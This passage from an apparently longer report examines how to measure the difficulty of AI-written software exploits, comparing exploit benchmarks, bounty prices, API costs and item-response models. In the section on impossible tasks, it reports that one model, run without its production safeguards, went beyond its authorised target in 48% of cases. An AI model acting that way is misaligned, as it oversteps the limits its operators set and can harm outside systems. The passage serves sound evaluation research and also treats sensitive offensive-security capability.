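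The success rates differ widely. With the defences on, Mythos Preview exploited 44% of the V8 flaws in ExploitBench and 9% of those in ExploitGym. ExploitBench provides the patch and allows three runs, and according to Cheng and colleagues its flaws come from a public tracker of V8 exploits, so they are probably more exploitable than a typical ClusterFuzz crash. Time limits could also explain much of the gap. In the ExploitBench runs that got beyond the sandbox, Mythos Preview took an average of two hours and five minutes to do so, and ExploitGym stops runs after two hours.

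### When the agent exploits a different flaw

Mythos Preview read the secret in 226 ExploitGym tasks, but in 69 of them it used a flaw other than the intended one. GPT-5.5 read the secret in 210 tasks and used a different flaw in 90 of them. Usually, the agent found a more useful flaw close to the one it was studying. Less often, it decided that the intended flaw was unexploitable and looked for a new one elsewhere in the program.

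The designers count only exploits of the intended flaw as successes. This widens Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 from 8%, measured by secrets read, to 31%.

Someone who wants to know how hard it is to break into an old program should count all 226, because an attacker doesn't care which flaw works. For the difficulty of a particular flaw, the 157 are the right starting point, but the other 69 runs shouldn't count as failures. An agent that has found an easier way in has little reason to keep working on the intended flaw, so nobody knows whether it could have exploited that flaw. Excluding such runs raises Mythos Preview's success rate from 17.5% to 18.9% and GPT-5.5's from 13.4% to 14.9%.

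A program can check whether an agent has read a secret, but deciding which flaw the agent used takes more judgement, so ExploitGym has AI agents read the record of each successful run. ExploitGym compared these judges with people's verdicts on 58 runs. A judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with all 58, and one based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with 56. In the other two runs, the Claude judge accepted an unrelated exploit as the intended one. For most of the models tested, ExploitGym used both judges and sent disagreements to people.

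Anthropic carried out the Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview runs, and only the Claude-based judge graded them. That judge wrongly accepted two of the 28 unrelated exploits in the comparison. If it made mistakes at the same rate in the full results, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be unrelated exploits, too few to change the ranking. ExploitGym reports that Mythos Preview also had an extra file of instructions, although Cheng and colleagues describe the prompts as identical for all models.

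ExploitBench's automatic checks avoid errors of judgement, but they may not detect when an agent exploits a flaw other than the intended one. Lee and Brumley describe the checks for memory control as running on the vulnerable version. An old version of V8 can also contain flaws that Google fixed later, and an agent might remember one of those. Running each finished exploit on a version with only the intended flaw fixed would show whether this happened, because an exploit that still works there uses another flaw.

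### When nobody can exploit the flaw

Some of ExploitGym's tasks may have no solution. The KernelCTF flaws come with a working exploit, but many others come from systems that search for crashes, and nobody has shown that an attacker could use them to do more than cause a crash. On V8, agents succeeded more often with flaws that people had reported than with those found by ClusterFuzz, one of these systems, as one would expect if more of ClusterFuzz's flaws are unexploitable.

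If a share $q$ of the tasks is impossible and an agent solves a share $s$ of all of them, its success rate on the possible ones is

$$s_{\text{possible}} = \frac{s}{1 - q}$$

If half of the V8 tasks were impossible, Mythos Preview's 20.5% would become 41% on the rest. The formula can also be used to test comparisons between V8 and the kernel. If all the V8 tasks are possible, about 70% of the kernel tasks would have to be impossible for Mythos Preview's rates on the two to be equal. For GPT-5.5, 22% of the kernel tasks would have to be impossible.

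Models can also fail by running out of time. GPT-5.5 reached the two-hour limit on 36% of the tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%. The designers then gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 six hours per task. Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still solving tasks well past the second hour. Together, all the models had solved 190 tasks under the two-hour limit. The longer runs raised the total to 239, so at least 49 tasks that had looked too hard were solvable, although a second attempt may have helped as much as the extra time.

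Agents also fail when they refuse a task, give up early or are blocked by safety filters. ExploitGym reports 36 refusals by GPT-5.4 and 23 by GLM-5.1. Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than the older Opus 4.6 (7 vs. 15), partly because it often decided early that a flaw was unexploitable. OpenAI's usual safety filters blocked GPT-5.5 before its first command in 88% of cases, and it exploited nothing with them on. Results from that setup alone would make every flaw look impossible to exploit.

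Where possible, a designer should include a working exploit with each task to prove the task is possible, and keep it away from the agent. Tasks without one can stay in the benchmark under a separate label, such as "triggered, no known exploit". The label can change once any agent or person exploits the flaw with the same defences on. The task is then known to be possible, and earlier failures on it become evidence of difficulty. Impossible tasks also need careful isolation. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports a test with difficult or impossible tasks in which GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time.

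### Choosing between the designs

Lee and Brumley limit turns instead of time because a time limit penalises models that run on slow or busy servers. They point out that under ExploitGym's two-hour limit, some models had about eight times as many turns as others. But the amount of work in a turn also varies. The amount of text that models write per turn varies about threefold, and ExploitBench's instructions encourage them to give several commands at once. A time limit is closer to what an attacker or defender experiences, but the results depend on the servers as well as the model. Evaluators should record turns, time and text whichever one they limit, and note how each failed run ended.

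| | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent gets | Description and unpatched code | Description, patch and source code | Description, source code and a triggering input |
| Success | A crash | Any of 16 flags | Reading a secret through the intended flaw |
| Grading | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic for the secret, AI judges for the flaw |
| Limit | About 100 iterations | 300 turns, three runs | Two hours, one run |
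| Defences | Not part of the test | All on | Off, then on for the successes |
| Claim about difficulty it supports | How hard it is to trigger a flaw from its description | Which step stops a given model on a well-defended target | How much a set of defences adds, and roughly how kinds of software compare |

ExploitBench's tiers are the best of these for ranking flaws that no agent can exploit yet. If a benchmark recorded only full exploits, GPT-5.5's main runs would count as 41 identical failures. The tiers show that it stopped at the faulty code on 14 flaws, after triggering the flaw on another 14, and at the sandbox on 11, and that it got further on two. These counts assume that whenever it reached one tier on a flaw, it had also reached all the lower tiers.

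That assumption usually holds, but in one successful run, Mythos Preview controlled memory inside the sandbox before it produced a crash. So the tiers are ordered by what an attacker could do with them, and an agent may reach them in a different order. The steps between tiers also differ in size, so averages of tier numbers mean little. For example, going from Tier 5 to Tier 4 may be a much smaller step than going from Tier 3 to Tier 2.

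### Stages for web flaws

Lee and Brumley view exploiting a web flaw as a single step, which is right for flaws that take one request. The agent's request reaches the faulty code and does the damage at the same moment, so there is no stage in between to grade, and the hard part is often finding the flaw.

Other web attacks take several steps, such as the chains of two to four in CVE-Bench's companion set. A designer could grade these in stages, for example:

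1. The agent gets the access that the attack needs, such as an ordinary account.
2. It reaches the faulty part of the application.
3. It gets a response from the vulnerable version that the patched version doesn't give.
4. It achieves the goal of the task.

The third stage uses ExploitBench's comparison of the vulnerable and fixed versions, which should work just as well for a website. The comparison would also show when an agent got in through a different flaw, as happened with CVE-Bench's payroll system, because that attack would work on both versions. CVE-Bench's eight goals can't serve as stages because, for example, reading a file isn't a step towards making a site stop responding.

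Designers can test whether a stage is worth keeping by counting the runs that get past it. If 30 runs reach the faulty part of an application and 29 of them achieve the goal, the stages in between add almost no information, and the designer can merge them. If only six achieve the goal, those stages show where the other 24 stopped.

Evaluators can't compare stage numbers between different kinds of software. An agent that reaches the third stage of this web scale has shown that a flaw responds to its input, which is closer to ExploitBench's Tier 4 than to control of V8's memory. But within one type of application, they can rank flaws by the share of runs that reach each stage, as long as the information, limits and defences stay the same.

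## Estimating difficulty from prices, running costs and AI solve rates

Evaluators who have neither human solve times nor a staged grader can still estimate difficulty from what somebody paid for a flaw or its exploit, what it cost to have an AI system write the exploit, or how many models succeeded. These numbers are easy to collect and look exact, but each depends on much more than exploit difficulty.

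### What a price pays for

Each of the 40 flaws in *BountyBench* has a price, from $10 to $30,485. The prices are awards from bug bounty programmes, in which organisations pay outsiders to report flaws. The designers wanted to express agents' performance as economic value. An award also shows that the organisation thought the flaw important enough to pay for.

*BountyBench* sets three tasks for each flaw: finding it (Detect), exploiting it given the full bug report (Exploit) and fixing it (Patch). The designers' own agent, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and allowed up to three attempts per task, succeeded on 5% of the Detect tasks and 67.5% of the Exploit tasks, even though the flaws and their bounties were the same in both. A bounty mainly rewards finding the flaw, so it is a poor guide to the difficulty of tasks that start with the flaw already found.

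Even when a buyer pays for a finished exploit, the price only has to lie between two other amounts. If $C$ is what the seller expects the work to cost and $V$ is what the exploit is worth to the buyer, a sale at price $P$ normally requires

$$C \le P \le V$$

An exploit's price gives a rough upper limit on the seller's expected cost, though some people sell for less than their cost because they want the reputation. How far the price exceeds that cost depends on how many people can supply such an exploit and how much the buyer can spend.

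The price of an exploit can depend heavily on who is buying it. According to Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars*, the hacking contest Pwn2Own has paid $20,000 for an exploit that gives an ordinary Linux user root access, while another contest, TyphoonPWN, has paid $70,000. Nothing suggests that the TyphoonPWN exploits took three and a half times as much work.

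The price can also be far above the cost. Enter.co's *OpenAI* reports that an OpenAI system produced 21 valid exploits for Google's KernelCTF programme for $32,936, or about $1,570 each. If Google accepts them all, the rewards would total about $1.5 million, roughly 45 times the $32,936 spent. That figure excludes salaries and the cost of developing the model, but the rewards are still a poor guide to what these exploits cost to produce.

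Google's v8CTF programme offers $10,000 for a working V8 exploit. This fixed reward can't be used to rank V8 flaws by difficulty, since an exploit that took a weekend earns as much as one that took three months. Exploit brokers, who buy exploits for resale, advertise higher prices for some targets than for others, so their price lists could be used to rank targets roughly. But the prices are usually maximum offers for a type of target, not records of sales. They also depend on qualities that a benchmark may not test, such as stability. Cheng and colleagues note that buyers often need a stable exploit because they may get only one chance to use it.

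The dollar values in Anthropic's SCONE-bench measure only harm. Agents attack smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) in a simulation, and their score is the money they steal. In the version with 12 recent attacks, Mythos Preview took $35 million, $15 million more than the second-highest-scoring model. A contract holding ten times as much money would add ten times as much to the score, even if its flaw were no harder to exploit.

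### Whether higher bounties go with lower success

If bounties track difficulty, agents should fail more often on flaws with larger bounties. *BountyBench* gives no dollar totals for its Exploit tasks, so this can't be checked for them from the published totals. For the Patch tasks, dividing each agent's total awards by the number of flaws it fixed gives a rough test.

The four agents that fixed the fewest flaws (14 to 20 of the 40) averaged $213 to $230 per fix. The other four fixed 24 to 36 and averaged $393 to $470. The weaker agents therefore missed a disproportionate share of the expensive flaws, as one would expect if those were harder to fix.

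A few large awards could explain the whole difference, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed only four more flaws than GPT-4.1 with the same agent program, but its fixes were worth $6,865 more. Similarly, much of Mythos Preview's lead on SCONE-bench came from being the only model to exploit all 12 flaws, including one in a contract called Makina that no other model exploited. A single contract is weak evidence, and neither result involves exploiting ordinary software.

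A proper test would compare each flaw's award with the share of agents that exploited it, separately for each bounty programme. If programmes were pooled, one that pays well for easy flaws could hide a real link between award and difficulty, and one that pays little for easy flaws could create a false link.

### What $1,280 per exploit means

In mid-October 2026, OpenAI ran an unreleased model against the latest Linux kernel. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), one group of agents picked out the security-relevant code that ordinary users can reach, about 7% of the kernel, and a second group searched it for flaws. Other agents tried to trigger each suspected flaw and then to write exploits for the most promising ones, on machines with a standard Linux distribution's protections switched on.

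The run cost $1,213,430 in API fees. OpenAI divides this by the 948 distinct flaws with a working root exploit and gets $1,279 per flaw, though the result rounds to $1,280. Dividing by a different count gives a different average. The number of flaws classed as able to give root comes from Punto Informatico's *OpenAI trova 948 vulnerabilità in Linux con un nuovo modello AI*.

| What is counted | Number | Total cost divided by the number |
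|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 2,308 | $526 |
| Flaws that agents reproduced | 1,724 | $704 |
| Flaws classed as able to give root | 1,238 | $980 |
| Working root exploits | 1,169 | $1,038 |
| Distinct flaws behind those exploits | 948 | $1,280 |

None of these figures is the cost of exploiting a given flaw. The bill also covered the search, 291 demonstrations of information leaks and patch writing, but not the cost of the security researchers who review every exploit.

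Selection matters more, because the system found the 948 flaws itself, in code it had chosen, and then exploited them. The 1,169 exploits amount to 94% of the 1,238 flaws classed as able to give root, but that group includes only flaws that looked exploitable. The success rate can be far lower when somebody else picks the flaws. Mythos Preview, an older model from another company, exploited 6% of the kernel flaws in ExploitGym with most defences off.

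The average cost per exploit is also a poor measure of change. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 such exploits for $513,690, or about $3,090 each. The cost per exploit fell by 59% in three months, but the two runs didn't necessarily exploit the same flaws. The newer model may have exploited the earlier flaws more cheaply, or found many easy ones that the older model had missed.

Some of the exploits may be filed under the wrong flaw. In an early run, reviewers found that 20 of 200 claimed exploits had reached root through an unknown flaw instead of the assigned one. OpenAI then added an independent check. The figures are still OpenAI's own, though outsiders can see part of the result. Ten days after the run began, 61 of the root flaws had patches in the main kernel, 43 had patches awaiting inclusion, and developers were publicly discussing another 299.

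The $1,280 instead measures what an attacker pays per root exploit when any kernel flaw will do, which is probably more urgent for a defender to know. OpenAI concludes that, for the near future, defenders should treat a well-funded attacker's ordinary account on an unpatched system as root access.

### A cost curve for one flaw

The simplest cost for a single flaw includes the failures. If an attempt costs $c$ on average and succeeds with probability $p$, the expected spending up to the first success is

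$$\text{Expected cost} = \frac{c}{p}$$

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a search for new flaws in which a run that cost under $50 found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. It was one of about a thousand runs, which together cost just under $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings. They write that the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight". If no other run found the flaw, the expected cost of finding it again is nearer $20,000 than $50.

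The same warning applies to a Linux exploit that they report took Mythos Preview less than a day and cost under $2,000. They had given the model a list of 100 known kernel flaws and asked it to pick the potentially exploitable ones. It chose 40 and wrote exploits for more than half of those. The other 60 have no recorded cost because the model never tried to exploit them. After several thousand scans of the kernel, the model had also found flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it couldn't exploit any of them. A list of prices per successful exploit leaves out such flaws, which are the hardest ones.

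A cost curve would fix this by showing, for each flaw, the probability $F(x)$ that an agent has a working exploit by the time it has spent $x$ dollars. To draw the curve, an evaluator needs flaws that someone else selected, a full task specification, and repeated independent runs on every flaw with the same spending limit. The evaluator records how much each run had cost when it succeeded or stopped.

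In an invented example, an agent tries to exploit one flaw in ten runs, with a limit of $2,000 per run. Four succeed, at costs of $300, $600, $900 and $1,500, and the other six reach the limit. The successful runs cost $825 on average, but all ten together cost $15,300, or $3,825 per success. The share of runs that have succeeded reaches 40% at $1,500 and stays there up to the limit, so the median cost is above $2,000. Reporting only the $825 would make the flaw look less than a quarter as expensive as it is.

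Evaluators should also publish the number of tokens used, because otherwise a cut in token prices would make every flaw look easier to exploit. If the agent has to find the flaw too, they should list the search cost separately. When one search turns up 50 flaws, there is no correct way to divide its cost among them.

### Difficulty from solve rates

The cheapest measure is the share of models that fail a task, but this share depends on which models tried it. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, corrects for that by estimating the solvers' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together. In the one-parameter version, or Rasch model, the probability that agent $m$ solves task $j$ is

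$$p_{mj} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_m - b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the agent's ability and $b_j$ is the task's difficulty. When they are equal, the agent succeeds half the time. An equivalent form is

$$\ln\frac{p_{mj}}{1 - p_{mj}} = \theta_m - b_j$$

so two agents' log-odds of success differ by the same amount on every task.

The invented results below show how this works. Both agents attempted task A many times, but only the weaker agent attempted B and only the stronger one attempted C.

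| Task | Weaker agent | Stronger agent | Estimated difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | 73% | 1 |
| B | 50% | not tried (88% predicted) | 0 |
| C | not tried (12% predicted) | 50% | 2 |

On task A, the log-odds are −1 for the weaker agent and +1 for the stronger, so their abilities differ by 2. The scale has no natural zero, so the evaluator can set the weaker agent's ability to 0 and the stronger one's to 2. The weaker agent solved B half the time, so B's difficulty equals that agent's ability, 0. The stronger agent solved C half the time, so C's difficulty is 2. Tasks B and C have the same raw solve rate, but the model can give them different difficulties because both agents attempted A.

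Researchers have begun to apply this to agents. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues fitted the Rasch model to all 250 repair tasks in CWE-bench. They estimate that the strongest agent would solve 66 of the tasks less than half the time, with a 95% interval of 48 to 78 tasks. This estimate is more useful than an overall score because it indicates how much room the benchmark has left to measure improvement.

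*SecProbe* (2026), which tests coding agents on security vulnerabilities, uses a two-parameter model. This model extends the Rasch model with a number for each task that describes how sharply success rises with ability. The two models' rankings of agents had a correlation of 0.96, so the simpler Rasch model is probably good enough for ranking agents. This doesn't show that the two models would rank the tasks alike.

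The method gives accurate estimates only if the agents differ widely in ability, according to *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026), which estimates difficulties for 25 benchmarks from the results of 12 models. If every agent fails a task, the results fit any sufficiently high difficulty, and the software's estimate comes from its built-in assumptions. This is a serious limit for exploits, because the models tested on ExploitGym left 659 of its 898 tasks unsolved even with longer runs, and solve rates can't rank those by difficulty.

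### Why solve rates can't explain scores

Difficulty estimates based on a model's own results can't independently explain why that model failed. For example, it is circular to say that a model failed 30 tasks because they were the hardest in the benchmark if they were rated hard partly because it failed them. When every agent has the same number of attempts at every task, the Rasch model ranks tasks exactly as a count of failures would. Its scale is more convenient, but it adds no independent evidence about what caused the failures.

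The estimates also reflect other things that make models fail or succeed. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) lists feasibility, strictness of grading, familiarity and noise. An impossible task gets the highest difficulty estimate, and a loose grader makes a task look easy. Familiarity is a concern with known flaws. Carlini and colleagues saw Mythos Preview refer to published walkthroughs of a few Linux exploits, including one for CVE-2024-1086. If most models have read the walkthrough, the flaw's estimated difficulty reflects how hard the walkthrough is to follow.

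The problem remains even if the model fits the data well. In the same paper, the Rasch model ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 93.7% of the time. But this figure appears to be for the results used to fit the model. A model with a separate number for every agent and every task should reproduce those results fairly well.

Evaluators can avoid circular reasoning by estimating difficulty from one set of agents and using it to predict the results of an agent they left out. This tests whether the tasks that were hard for the other agents are also hard for the one left out. It doesn't explain why the tasks are hard, and agents trained on similar text may have the same weaknesses. To explain the difficulty, evaluators need a measure that doesn't depend on AI results, such as the time humans take or an expert rating made beforehand.

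### The Firefox experiment

Anthropic's tests on Firefox show how much a difficulty estimate can depend on the model. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit flaws it had found in the browser's JavaScript engine. Several hundred runs cost about $4,000 in total and produced two exploits. That is about $2,000 per exploit, but with only two successes, the 95% interval runs from about $550 to $16,500.

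Mythos Preview later produced 181 working exploits in a more formal version of the same test. Anthropic's system card for the model describes 250 attempts, five at each of 50 groups of crashes, which makes the success rate 72%. The agent had to read a secret and copy it to another folder. The test left out the browser's process sandbox and some other defences.

These tasks look nearly impossible when rated by Opus 4.6's results, but most look easy when rated by Mythos Preview's. If Opus 4.6's rate was 2 in 250, the two models' solve rates differ by 5.8 in log-odds, which is about the difference between a 5% and a 95% chance of solving a single task. Difficulty estimates from one generation of models may therefore be useless for estimating the ability of the next, even if the tasks stay in the same order of difficulty.

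In this experiment, the flaws' order of difficulty probably differed between models. Almost all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two flaws, whichever group of crashes it started from, so the 250 attempts provide good evidence about those two and very little about the rest. If every model found the same flaws easiest, removing those two should not have helped any model, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better when Anthropic reran the test without them.

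Anthropic's explanation, based on a few transcripts, is that Sonnet 4.6 also recognised the two flaws as the best candidates but couldn't use them to control memory, and that without them it looked further and did better with other flaws. If this is right, the models agreed about which flaws were promising but differed in which ones they could exploit. But the agent chose which flaw to work on, so the result reflects its choices as well as the flaws' difficulty. Assigning each flaw separately would show whether Sonnet 4.6 found those two harder.

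### One scale for people and models

The best evidence for a common scale comes from software tasks. According to *Agent psychometrics* (2026), a separate 2026 study by Liu and colleagues (not the PACEbench paper) found that a task's item response difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human completion time. If $b_j = a + k\log_2 t_j$, where $t_j$ is the time people need, the Rasch model becomes

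$$\ln\frac{p_{mj}}{1 - p_{mj}} = (\theta_m - a) - k\log_2 t_j$$

This is the same curve that METR uses for its time horizons. A measure based only on AI results and one based only on human work therefore lead to the same formula, which suggests that people and models find similar things hard. The Cybench and PACEbench results also support this where tasks differ widely in difficulty, since models did worse on the hacking tasks that people found harder.

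Human and AI scales of difficulty are also likely to rank some flaws differently. Carlini and colleagues argue that some defences mainly make exploitation tedious, and that models get through tedious steps quickly. Others, such as randomised kernel addresses, are barriers that an attacker has to find a way around. A flaw that takes a specialist three weeks of tedious trial and error to exploit could therefore be easy for a model, while the model could fail on one that takes the specialist three days but needs a new idea. The V8 exploit plan that two human experts dismissed as too complex, and that Mythos Preview carried out, may be an example of the first kind.

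Mythos Preview has also needed only hours to write exploits that penetration testers told Anthropic would have taken them weeks. This is compatible with either view, because the order of difficulty wouldn't change if the model were faster by the same factor on everything.

On balance, one scale is a reasonable assumption for telling a beginner's web flaw from a full browser exploit, and a risky one for ranking two browser exploits. To test it on exploits, researchers would give people and agents the same flaws under the same conditions, estimate difficulty separately for each, and compare the two. They should expect an imperfect match even if there is only one scale, because both estimates contain errors. If $r_h$ and $r_m$ are the reliabilities of the human and model estimates (the share of their variation that isn't error), then

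$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_h r_m}$$

If reliability is 0.6 for people and 0.8 for models, even a perfect relation would appear as a correlation of 0.69. The flaws far from the line deserve more attention than the correlation itself. If most of them involve the same defence or the same kind of tedious work, the researchers have found a kind of flaw for which human times are misleading, and they can check this with new flaws of that kind.
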